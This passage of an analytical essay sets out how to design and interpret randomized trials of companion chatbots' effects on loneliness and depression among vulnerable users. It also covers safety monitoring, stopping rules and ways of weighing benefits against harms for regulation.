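The team could recruit newcomers, who have never used a chatbot for company but are willing to try, or people who already use one. With newcomers, the team can measure isolation before the chatbot can affect it. Existing users are closer to the people a regulator worries about, but some may be isolated because of the chatbot. Their isolation at the start of the trial can therefore help show which users gain from stopping, but it can't show which people should avoid chatbots in the first place.

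Starting to use a chatbot and stopping can have different effects, so a trial that mixed the two would produce an average that measures neither. It would be better to run two linked trials with the same questionnaires, one giving newcomers a chatbot and the other asking existing users to stop. If the team can run only one, the newcomer trial is the better choice for deciding what warnings people should see when they sign up.

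In either trial, the team should keep recruiting until isolated or depressed people make up half the sample. It should also report results separately for isolation and depression. If a chatbot helped isolated people and harmed depressed people by the same amount, the combined group might show no effect.

Recruiting so many vulnerable people distorts the overall average, which the team has to correct. If the chatbot lowers wellbeing by 0.10 SD among vulnerable people and raises it by 0.10 SD among others, the average in the trial is zero. If vulnerable people make up a fifth of the population, the average there is:

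(0.2 × −0.10) + (0.8 × 0.10) = +0.06 SD

Finding participants can take a lot of screening. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to enrol 625 in their trial of a two-week break from AI, partly because participants had to use a particular browser and accept the payment offered. At that rate, enrolling 1,400 people would require screening nearly 18,000.

### How many people the trial needs

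The team decides that it wants to detect a difference of 0.2 SD between the chatbot's effect on vulnerable people and its effect on others. On the 8-to-32 loneliness scale, with an SD of 5, that is one point. With four equal groups (vulnerable people and others, with and without the chatbot), an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level requires:

people needed = 16 × 7.85 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 3,140

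Adjusting for loneliness at the start removes the part of the variation that starting scores can predict. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8, the number falls to:

3,140 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 1,130

If 20% of participants drop out, the team has to recruit 1,130 ÷ 0.8, or about 1,400 people. This number depends heavily on the assumptions behind it:

| Assumption | People to recruit |
|---|---|
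| Original plan | 1,400 |
| Starting and final scores correlate at 0.7 | 2,000 |
| 63% drop out, as in the year-long Character.AI survey | 3,050 |
| Vulnerable people make up only 10% of the sample | 3,900 |
| The difference to detect is 0.1 SD | 5,650 |

Each trial would need 1,400 people, so the two linked trials would need 2,800. Even then, each trial would have only a 44% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13 SD, which would be large enough to matter.

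A difference in effect between vulnerable people and others would not prove harm, because the chatbot might help vulnerable people a little and others a lot. The team therefore also needs to report the effect among vulnerable people alone. If about 565 of them complete the trial, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.10 SD, so the team could rule out all but fairly small average harms to them.

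### How to assign the chatbot

The theory of randomised experiments grew out of farming. In *Instrumental Variables*, a 2014 review, Imbens contrasts plots of land, which have no influence over which fertiliser they get, with people, who can refuse a treatment or seek it out. The way researchers deal with people's choices determines whose effect they estimate:

| Method | What researchers randomise | Whose effect they estimate |
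|---|---|---|
| Assigned use | Whether people get a chatbot | Everyone who joined, including people who would never have chosen one |
| Encouragement | An offer, such as a free subscription | People who use a chatbot only because of the offer |
| Deactivation | A paid break | Existing users who will stop for the payment |
| Platform rollout | A new feature | Existing users, but only for that feature |

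For newcomers, assigning people to use a chatbot is the most efficient method. Researchers can't make participants talk to it, so they should compare everyone by assigned group, however much they used it. Cachia and colleagues did this in their trial of the Flourish app, which students used on an average of 3.5 days a week. Leaving out people who rarely opened the app would have removed anyone who disliked it.

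Daily reminders increase use but make it less natural. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau compromised by sending people daily prompts to use a therapy chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, then leaving them with access but no prompts for another four. A study of companions should give people access to a chatbot and let them decide how often to use it. The comparison group could write one sentence a day in a journal, answer the same questionnaires and agree not to use any chatbot for company. Both groups could still use AI for work.

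In an encouragement design, the team instead makes a random half of participants an offer and lets everyone decide whether to use a chatbot. If 60% of people with the offer use one, against 20% without it, participants fall into three types:

| Type of person | With the offer | Without it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would use a chatbot anyway | Uses it | Uses it | 20% |
| Complier | Uses it | Doesn't use it | 40% |
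| Would refuse either way | Doesn't use it | Doesn't use it | 40% |

The offer changes behaviour only among the compliers, so any difference in loneliness between the two halves must come from them. If loneliness averages 20.2 with the offer and 20.0 without it:

effect on compliers = (20.2 − 20.0) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = +0.5 points of loneliness

Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this quantity the local average treatment effect. The calculation assumes that nobody avoids chatbots because of the offer and that the offer affects loneliness only by changing chatbot use. An email about loneliness might break the second assumption by prompting someone to ring a friend.

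Compliers are the right people to study if a health service is considering free subscriptions. They are less useful for studying dependence, because the people most drawn to a companion would probably have used one anyway. An encouragement design also needs a much larger sample. Since the offer changes the behaviour of only 40% of people, the difference to detect shrinks to 40% of its size. The team would therefore have to recruit about six times as many people (1 ÷ 0.4²), or roughly 8,800 instead of 1,400.

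Paying existing users to deactivate is the most direct method, but it misses people who value their companion more than the payment. A larger payment would attract more of them, but it might pressure people who need the money to take a break they have reason to fear. The team could instead randomly assign a limit of 15 minutes a day, which attached users may be more willing to accept. It should pay both groups the same for completing surveys, so that neither has more financial reason to stay in the study.

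With a company's help, the team could randomise a feature such as memory among hundreds of thousands of users, but few of them would answer a survey. If the feature drove unhappy users away, those left to answer would look happier even if it had helped nobody. The team should therefore measure loneliness in a panel of users first, then randomise the feature within the panel and follow everyone, including those who leave. Panel members should also explicitly agree to take part, because accepting an app's terms of service is not consent to an experiment on their loneliness. In the ChatGPT trial that OpenAI ran with MIT, Phang and colleagues obtained ethics approval and participants' explicit consent to analyse their individual data.

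### Recording what people would choose

Assigned use leaves the team unsure whether the result applies to people who would choose a chatbot for themselves. A preference design addresses this. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*, propose asking everyone what they would prefer, then randomly either assigning them an option or letting them choose. In the newcomer trial, this would mean adding a third group that is free to choose. Take a case in which 40% choose the chatbot:

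| Group | Loneliness of people who would choose it | Loneliness of people who would not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned the chatbot | 21 | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| Assigned no chatbot | 22 | 18 | 19.6 |
| Free to choose | 21 | 18 | 19.2 |

The researchers can't see who would have chosen what in the two assigned groups, but the averages are enough. The free-choice group differs from the group with no chatbot only because the choosers in it have one. It differs from the group assigned the chatbot only because the non-choosers in it don't. Therefore:

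effect on choosers = (19.2 − 19.6) ÷ 0.40 = −1.0 points of loneliness

effect on non-choosers = (19.5 − 19.2) ÷ 0.60 = +0.5 points of loneliness

Comparing only the two assigned groups would give an average effect of −0.1, which shows neither result. Knox and colleagues show that when participants can choose among more than two options, the averages usually give only a range of possible answers, so the team should offer only two.

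The team could use fewer participants by skipping the free-choice group and estimating the effect separately for people who say they want a chatbot. With 1,130 people completing the trial, the margin of error for the 40% who want one would be about ±0.11 SD, compared with about ±0.21 SD if the team added a free-choice group of 350 and used the averages. But the smaller design relies on people accurately saying what they would do. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems*, a 2023 paper on this problem, points out that people have no incentive to state a preference truthfully if it has no influence on what they get. The team should therefore ask everyone whether they want a chatbot and also include the free-choice group, which shows how often people do what they said they would.

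All of this assumes that a chatbot has the same effect on someone who chose it as on the same person assigned to it, which may not be true. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Among the 944 people analysed, only those who had preferred AI rated it clearly above a human for empathy. But a language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whichever partner people had preferred, so the replies themselves don't seem to explain the difference.

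As a partial check, the team can compare people who wanted a chatbot and were assigned one with people in the free-choice group who wanted one. If they fare differently, either being free to choose affects how people fare or some people changed their minds.

An older design randomises only people with no preference and gives everyone else what they want. It is easier to defend ethically, but it would not randomise the people who most want a companion, who may be at the greatest risk of becoming dependent on one.

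### Switching the chatbot on and off for one person

All these designs estimate averages over groups of people. Repeated randomisation within one person can come closer to an individual effect. In a single-person trial, Ruth, the widowed ChatGPT user, might toss a coin each morning for 40 days to decide whether she may use the chatbot that evening, and rate her loneliness from 0 to 100 at bedtime. If her ratings vary from day to day with an SD of 15 and she has 20 evenings of each kind, the standard error of the difference is:

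15 × √(1/20 + 1/20) = 4.7 points

The margin of error is about ±9 points, so the trial could detect only a large effect on Ruth. Medical researchers have used single-person trials to choose treatments for individual patients, but *Patient preferences for Personalized (N-of-1) Trials*, by Moise, Wood and colleagues, notes that they are not widely used.

If many people each run such a trial, the results can also show how much the effect varies between them, provided that researchers allow for chance. Imagine that the chatbot lowers loneliness by 3 points on average and that the estimates for individuals have an SD of 6. Some of that spread is chance error:

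true SD of effects = √(6² − 4.7²) ≈ 3.7 points

If the effects follow a bell curve, the chatbot makes about 21% of people lonelier on the evenings they use it. Counting the people whose individual estimates show increased loneliness would give 31%. Being able to estimate the share of people harmed is an advantage over an ordinary trial, which can only put limits on it.

A micro-randomised trial randomises small decisions that a chatbot makes repeatedly. Every evening, for example, the software might randomise whether it ends the conversation by suggesting that the user call a friend. With data from many users and evenings, researchers can estimate whether the suggestion leads to more calls that night, and whether it works better after a lonely day.

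Both methods depend on the effect appearing quickly and wearing off before the next coin toss. For a person's mood over an evening, that is plausible. For friendships, it isn't. Imagine that each evening with the chatbot makes Ruth 3 points less lonely that night but, because she turns down an invitation, 0.1 points lonelier on every later day. After 50 such evenings, the lasting harm has reached 5 points:

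loneliness on an evening with the chatbot = −3 + 5 = 2 points above where it would have been

loneliness on an evening without it = 5 points above where it would have been

Ruth's trial would still show that she is 3 points less lonely on chatbot evenings. The slow harm raises her loneliness equally on both kinds of evening, so it cancels out in the comparison, and she would conclude that the chatbot was good for her.

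There is evidence of such carry-over. After the five-minute conversation in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, 70% of people assigned to AI said they would choose AI for their next emotional conversation, compared with 46% of those assigned to a human. Effects can also build up with repetition. Kirk and colleagues found no significant difference in emotional health after a single conversation between people who discussed personal matters and people who discussed politics. After a month of conversations, the personal group was slightly worse off, which the researchers interpret as a missed benefit rather than direct harm. A break between periods gives short-lived effects time to fade, but a friend who has stopped calling may not start again within a week. The team should use within-person randomisation for questions about mood or sleep that night, and compare separate groups for loneliness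 after three months.

### Enrolling people at risk

Researchers can protect vulnerable people by excluding them from a trial, but doctors and regulators then learn nothing from it about the users who worry them most. Clinical chatbot trials differ in whom they exclude.

*Safety and User Experience* (2025) reports a two-week trial of Woebot, a self-help chatbot, that compared a version using generative AI with a scripted one among 160 adults. The trial excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. A separate program checked everything participants typed, withheld worrying messages from the language model, and offered helplines instead. The trial had guidelines for stopping after a serious safety event, but no such event occurred.

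The Therabot trial enrolled 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the app responded to signs of suicidal thinking with a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Symptoms improved more among people using Therabot than among those on a waiting list. But staff monitored Therabot during the trial, and a commercial companion without that monitoring could be more dangerous.

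In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) kept suicidal participants in a study of a wellbeing chatbot called Sona and arranged for clinicians to call them. In the first phase, 13% of 624 people reported thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. In the second, which was limited to people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, 20.5% of 650 did. Clinicians began trying to reach people an average of about 11 minutes after an alert, but spoke to or exchanged messages with only 31% of them in the first phase and 42% in the second. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls helped.

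At those rates, about 180 to 290 of the team's 1,400 participants would report such thoughts at the start. Even if clinicians reached 42% of them, more than 100 people would not respond. The team should therefore collect an emergency contact for everyone and ask about suicide only when staff are on duty, as Glasner and colleagues did.

The safety procedures can also bias the results. If software scans conversations for signs of crisis, only people with the chatbot can trigger it, so they will get more calls from clinicians. An apparent benefit of the chatbot might then come from those calls. The team can reduce this problem by giving both groups the same regular questionnaire and responding to the answers in the same way. In the second phase of the Sona study, only 50 of 284 alerts came from conversations, so questionnaires would catch many of the people at risk. The team should still act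 on signs of crisis in the conversations and report how many extra calls result.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that most plans for referring people in crisis were underdeveloped and that few studies monitored harmful events systematically. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, weekly links to health information and a long debriefing at the end. Participants pressed the button only for technical faults. But someone slowly withdrawing from friends may not recognise this as harm, so a button can't replace regular questions.

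The newcomer trial could reasonably exclude people with a current suicidal plan and refer them to urgent care, but admit people with depression or passing suicidal thoughts, who would keep any treatment they already have. Giving a companion to people with a history of psychosis for research would be difficult to justify, because a chatbot that agrees with a delusion could do serious damage. But some of them already use one, and the team could randomly give half of these users an added safeguard, such as a chatbot that questions implausible beliefs. The comparison would test whether the safeguard helps without exposing anyone to a new risk, but it would not measure how much harm the companion does.

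### When to stop the trial

An independent committee should check the results while the trial is running, and it should check vulnerable people separately. Consider what it might see once 700 people have completed three months, counting those whose depression has clearly worsened:

| | Worse with the chatbot | Worse without it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated or depressed | 35 of 175 | 18 of 175 |
| Everyone else | 9 of 175 | 18 of 175 |
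| All participants | 44 of 350 | 36 of 350 |

The difference across all participants could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), but the difference among vulnerable people is much less likely to be (p = 0.01). A stopping rule based on the overall result would let the trial continue while the chatbot appeared to be harming half the participants.

The team might decide in advance to stop giving the chatbot to vulnerable people if the p-value for harm among them falls below 0.02 at this one check. If the chatbot had no effect, the team would have about a 1% chance of stopping by mistake. Checking every week would protect people sooner but produce more false alarms, and a trial that stops when harm looks high by chance tends to overestimate it. The committee can reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to announce a benefit. After stopping, the team should keep following the people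 who lost access, since losing a companion has risks too.

### A checklist for judging a published study

Few studies will pass every check below. A survey without random assignment can still suggest who might be at risk, but it is weak evidence about whom the chatbot harmed.

| Question to ask | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| What did people do instead of using the chatbot? | They sat doing nothing, or the study had no comparison group |
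| Did chance decide who used it? | Users chose for themselves, and lonely people may choose differently |
| Whose effect does the study estimate? | The conclusions cover attached users, but the participants were newcomers |
| Whom did the entry rules exclude? | The study calls a chatbot safe after turning away people in crisis |
| When did researchers measure vulnerability? | They measured it after months of use, which may have changed it |
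| Did they test the difference between subgroups directly? | They report a significant effect in one subgroup and not in another |
| How precise is the estimate of that difference? | The study reports "no difference" without a confidence interval |
| Did they name the outcome and the subgroups in advance? | One striking result comes from dozens of tests |
| Could the outcomes reveal harm? | The study measured only satisfaction, minutes of use or mood after a chat |
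| Did the study last long enough? | A few days of use support a claim about friendships |
| Who left, and did anyone follow them up? | More people left one group, or the analysis covers only people who kept using the chatbot |
| How did researchers look for serious harm? | They relied on participants to report it |
| Who ran the study and holds the data? | The maker of the chatbot did both, and nobody else can check the results |

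## Weighing benefits to some users against harms to others

Even if a study passed every check, a regulator would still have to decide whether to welcome the product. Suppose the study found, as in the earlier invented population, that a month with a chatbot raises the wellbeing of 90% of users by 0.10 SD and lowers that of the other 10% by 0.60 SD. The average effect is +0.03 SD. The regulator's decision also depends on who will use the chatbot and on how much a loss to one person counts against gains to others, neither of which can be settled from the trial data.

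### The mix of users

If p is the share of users whom the chatbot harms:

average effect = (1 − p) × 0.10 − p × 0.60 = 0.10 − 0.70p

The average effect is zero when p, the share of users harmed, is one seventh, or about 14%. It would be +0.065 SD for a general-purpose assistant that harmed 5% of users and −0.075 SD for a companion app that harmed 25%. The same model could therefore do good on balance in one product and harm in the other, even if it affected each kind of person identically in both.

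General-purpose assistants may also put some users at risk. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. Yet people in their trial, who mostly used ChatGPT to get things done, became less lonely when they gave up AI assistants. A company therefore can't assume that few of its users are at risk just because few of them use its assistant for companionship.

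### From a trial to a platform

No company can see which of its users a chatbot harms, but it can ask them about characteristics that trials have measured. In the earlier version of the example, isolated people lose 0.075 SD on average and everyone else gains 0.056 SD. A fifth of the trial's participants are isolated, but suppose that half of an app's users are. Reweighting applies the trial's subgroup effects to the app's mix of users:

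(0.5 × −0.075) + (0.5 × 0.056) ≈ −0.01 SD

Researchers get the same result by counting each isolated participant 2.5 times (0.5 ÷ 0.2) and each of the others 0.625 times (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The average turns negative once isolated people make up more than three sevenths (about 43%) of users.

Reweighting trial results to represent a population of interest requires a strong assumption. As *Extending Inferences from Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations* (2024) explains, people with the same measured characteristics must have the same distribution of outcomes in the trial and in that population, both with and without the treatment. An isolated person who volunteers for a study may respond quite differently from one who already talks to a companion for three hours a night, and giving the volunteers more weight doesn't correct for that difference. Reweighting also can't remove the effect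 of trial staff who step in during a crisis.

The company may not know how many of its users are isolated, either. Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2020) address this kind of problem in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*. The simplest approach is to calculate the average effect for a range of plausible values. If between 30% and 60% of the app's users are isolated, the average effect lies between +0.02 and −0.02 SD, so the company would have to survey its users to learn even whether the average is positive.

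### How much a loss should count

So far, a loss of 0.60 SD has counted exactly six times as much as a gain of 0.10 SD. If losses instead count w times as much as gains of the same size, the sum becomes:

(0.90 × 0.10) − w × (0.10 × 0.60) = 0.09 − 0.06w

The net benefit turns negative once w, the weight given to harm relative to benefit, exceeds 1.5. Someone who thinks harm matters twice as much as benefit will therefore reject the chatbot, while someone who weights them equally will accept it, even though they agree on all the facts.

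The case for weighting harm more heavily than benefit comes from medicine. In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) interpret "do no harm" to mean that causing the death of a patient who would have survived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. On this view, a company that makes some people lonelier can't fully make up for it by comforting others.

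Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, reply that the two mistakes look symmetrical. A doctor who withholds a drug from a patient it would kill saves a life, and so does a doctor who gives it to a patient it would save. Valuing the first decision more highly assumes that acting wrongly is worse than wrongly failing to act. That assumption also favours whatever is already in place. With w = 2, launching the chatbot scores 0.09 − 2 × 0.06 = −0.03. If stopping exactly reversed the effect of starting, withdrawing it from existing users would score 0.06 − 2 × 0.09 = −0.12, so both the launch and the withdrawal would count as harmful.

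Equal weights have a practical advantage too, because a trial can then settle the sum. In the earlier loneliness example, 30% of people are lonely without the chatbot and 28% with it, so the share it helps exceeds the share it harms by two percentage points. The weighted sum, in percentage points, is:

share helped − w × share harmed = 2 − (w − 1) × share harmed

With equal weights, the last term is zero and the sum is 2. With w = 1.5, the sum also depends on the share of users harmed. That share could be anywhere from 0% to 28%, so the sum could range from +2 to −12.

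For such cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues consider choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most a decision-maker could lose by choosing it over the alternative. Offering the chatbot could be up to 12 points worse than withholding it, while withholding it could be at most 2 points worse than offering it, so this rule favors withholding it. The rule is very cautious, since the 12-point figure comes from the unlikely case in which the chatbot makes 28% of people lonely. When they applied their methods to an invasive heart test, the recommendations varied substantially with the weights and with the policy they used for comparison.

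Sarvet and Stensrud offer another definition of harm, which a trial can measure: a treatment harms a person if people with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. By this definition, offering the chatbot to isolated people harms all of them, including the three quarters who gain from it, while offering it to the others harms nobody. This fits how doctors choose treatments, which is by average results. But the definition depends on what the decision-maker knows. A company that never asked which users were isolated would be harming no one, so the definition needs to be paired with a duty to find out who is isolated.

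Another reason for unequal weights is that some people are worse off to begin with. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "priority view" for the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off the person receiving it is. John Rawls went further and proposed judging a society's basic institutions by how they affect its worst-off group.

Giving priority to the worse off can conflict with avoiding harm. In an earlier example, the 20% of users who are isolated gain 0.40 SD and the other 80% lose 0.10 SD, which adds up to zero:

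losses count 1.5 times: 0.08 − (1.5 × 0.08) = −0.04

isolated people count 1.5 times: (1.5 × 0.08) − 0.08 = +0.04

A regulator who wants to protect vulnerable people and a regulator who wants to do no harm would make opposite decisions about this chatbot.

A regulator can cap harm instead of weighting it. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, consider it unrealistic to demand that a policy harm nobody. They show how to maximise the average benefit while keeping the worst-case harm, meaning the greatest harm compatible with the data, below a set limit. Their method ranks groups by average gain divided by worst-case harm and treats the highest-ranked groups first. In one example, a new treatment raises the success rate by 50 percentage points in one group and 40 in another, but it could harm up to 15% of the first group and only 5% of the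 second. The second group scores higher (0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8, against 0.50 ÷ 0.15 = 3.3), so it gets the treatment first.

A cap suits severe outcomes such as psychiatric emergencies, because the regulator doesn't have to state how many evenings of comfort would outweigh one emergency. But somebody still has to choose the limit, and the worst-case figure may be far from the true one. In the loneliness example, a 10% cap would rule out the chatbot even if it had made nobody lonely, because the trial can't exclude a figure of 28%.

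### Loneliness points and suicide attempts

Without a cap, anyone who wants a single total has to put mild comfort and severe harm on the same scale. SD units don't provide that scale, because a loneliness effect of 0.10 SD and a depression effect of 0.10 SD may not matter equally, and a suicide attempt has no SD.

Economists have proposed a unit called the life-satisfaction year, which is a one-point increase in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. To use it, researchers must state how long an effect lasts. A nightly conversation that raises someone's satisfaction by one point for an hour adds up to 1/24 of a life-satisfaction year over a year.

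The unit can also cover deaths, but only if we assume which satisfaction score is as bad as being dead, and no trial can determine that score. Suppose that someone who dies by suicide would otherwise have lived another 50 years with a satisfaction of 7. If a score of 0 is as bad as being dead, the death is a loss of 50 × 7 = 350 life-satisfaction years. If the equivalent score is 2, the loss is 50 × (7 − 2) = 250.

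Now suppose that a chatbot raises life satisfaction by 0.03 SD on average for a year, apart from any deaths, and that the SD is 2 points. For a million users, the gain is:

1,000,000 × 0.03 × 2 = 60,000 life-satisfaction years

If each death is weighted at 350, this gain would outweigh up to 171 deaths. If the users' suicide rate had matched the worldwide rate of about 10 per 100,000, that many additional deaths would nearly triple it. Most people would reject that trade-off, which is a good reason to set a separate limit on severe harm.

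The total is also much less precise than it looks. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would give an interval of −0.06 to 0.12 SD, which means anything from a loss of 120,000 life-satisfaction years to a gain of 240,000. Suicide attempts are even harder to include. Most people survive them, so researchers would need to know how long survivors and their families suffer afterwards, and those suffering most may not answer surveys.

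Health services use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. QALYs make it easier to compare a chatbot with other ways of treating depression. But the EQ-5D, the questionnaire researchers most often use to calculate them, covers only mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Someone who lost friends because they used a chatbot could keep the same score unless they also became anxious or depressed. A QALY also normally counts the same whoever receives it, so using QALYs means weighting everyone equally unless the analyst adds other weights.

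### Whether companions deepen inequality

In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan focus less on total benefit and harm than on how they are distributed among users. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the researchers expect people with strong family ties and friendships to use a companion as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a difficult conversation. People who are isolated, or who can't easily get mental health care, are more likely to use it as a substitute. Over time, these users get less practice with other people and lose social skills, which makes human company harder to find. The researchers identify weak regulation as the most pressing gap in these users' protection.

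According to SmarterArticles, a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut reported in 1998 that new internet users had become slightly lonelier. By 2002, the average harm had mostly faded. In a second sample, though, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. This is an imperfect precedent for companion chatbots, because lonely people in 1990s chat rooms were talking to other people.

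Zhang Qiyang and colleagues offer a framework rather than a new trial, and its claim about unequal effects is still unproven. Lonely people do seem drawn to companion chatbots. In the 2024 study of 1,006 students who used Replika, 90% were lonely. But that is evidence about who uses the app, and the Character.AI survey found no good evidence that companionship use was associated with worse wellbeing among isolated users than among others.

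A widening gap also doesn't mean that isolated people are worse off. Suppose connected people average 7.0 on life satisfaction without chatbots and 7.2 with them, while isolated people average 5.0 without them and 5.1 with them. Chatbots then widen the gap from 2.0 to 2.1 points, though both groups gain. Barring isolated people from chatbots would return their average to 5.0 and widen the gap to 2.2. If chatbots instead lowered isolated people's average to 4.9, barring them would help. The choice depends on whether isolated people gain or lose, which can't be determined from a measure of inequality alone.

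Defenders of companion chatbots can reply that isolated people may have no better alternative. Someone who would otherwise watch television alone isn't giving up any practice with other people. In the same Replika study, 30 students (3%) said without prompting that the app had stopped them thinking about suicide. Their accounts make it risky to assume that lonely users would be better off without the app, though they don't measure its effect. *Synthetic companions, real risks*, from the American Institute for Boys and Men, a think tank, describes a "vulnerability paradox" in which the young people who might gain most also seem the most exposed to harm.

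The reply is weaker over longer periods, because a person's alternatives can change. A widow with nobody to talk to in January might have joined a choir by June if a chatbot had not filled her evenings. A council might also cut a befriending scheme because lonely residents now have chatbots.

### Restricting access, redesigning the chatbot or targeting safeguards

If a chatbot helps some people and harms others, a company or regulator can bar the people at risk, change the product for everyone, or add safeguards only for those who seem to need them. To compare these options, suppose the company serves the invented population in which a fifth of users are isolated. It can build a safer version that halves the loss to the people the original harms (to 0.30 SD) but also cuts everyone else's gain by a quarter (to 0.075 SD). It also has a questionnaire that correctly flags 70% of isolated users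 and wrongly flags 20% of the others.

| Response | Average effect with perfect screening | Average effect with the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | +0.030 SD | +0.030 SD |
| Bar isolated users | +0.045 SD | +0.032 SD |
| Give only isolated users the safer version | +0.041 SD | +0.037 SD |
| Give everyone the safer version | +0.038 SD | +0.038 SD |

Barring isolated users works best if screening is perfect, but is barely better than doing nothing if the company screens with the questionnaire. Out of a million users, the company would then bar 300,000, including 160,000 who aren't isolated, and miss 60,000 who are. Of those barred, 255,000 would have gained from the chatbot. Giving everyone the safer version does about as well as targeting it, and needs no screening. If losses count 1.5 times as much as gains, giving it to everyone does clearly better, at +0.023 SD against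 about +0.014 for targeting and +0.015 for barring.

How much harm a wrong flag does depends on the response to it. Barring a group does more good than harm only if the chatbot harms more than one in seven of its members, the same threshold as for the product as a whole. The chatbot harms 15% of the flagged group, just above that threshold. The safer version prevents a loss of 0.30 SD for each person harmed and leaves each of the others 0.025 SD worse off, so it does more good than harm when the chatbot harms more than one in 13. An even milder safeguard, such as a suggestion to ring a friend, would be worthwhile at a much lower risk, provided that it works.

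Barring people also causes harms that the table leaves out, including the distress of losing a companion. One user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) said they would take losing their companion "pretty bitterly" and look for another platform. Rules can also have wider effects than regulators intend. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), on China's regulatory transition, cites a news report that the assistants Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao removed their agent services as new rules on emotional companionship were about to take effect.

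Lawmakers often restrict access to companion chatbots by age because companies can check a user's age more easily than whether the user is isolated. The GUARD Act, which US senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Age is a crude guide to risk, since such a ban would keep out a sociable 17-year-old but not an isolated adult.

Redesigning a chatbot for all users avoids having to decide who is vulnerable. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that personality and warmth encourage people to treat chatbots as social beings, which may put many kinds of user at risk. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) hypothesizes that the lack of a natural end to these relationships is also a problem. According to PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy*, one research team suggests limiting session length or encouraging people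 to seek offline company after an intense conversation. The team's evidence comes from students who read imagined scenarios, so a company should test such changes before relying on them. Making a chatbot less warm might do the average user little harm, since a warmer one did not improve wellbeing in the month-long UK trial, but it could do more harm to someone who has no other source of warmth.

Targeted safeguards preserve more of the benefit, but a single questionnaire at sign-up won't be enough to identify everyone who needs them. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* argues that some vulnerabilities emerge through repeated conversations, so nobody can fully specify them in advance. A happily married user might pass the questionnaire and lose their partner a year later. The company could repeat the questions or watch for warning signs in conversations, but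 it would then have a list of its loneliest customers, which it could use to keep them talking. A regulator that required such screening would need to forbid that use, and should let adults flagged by mistake switch the safeguard off.
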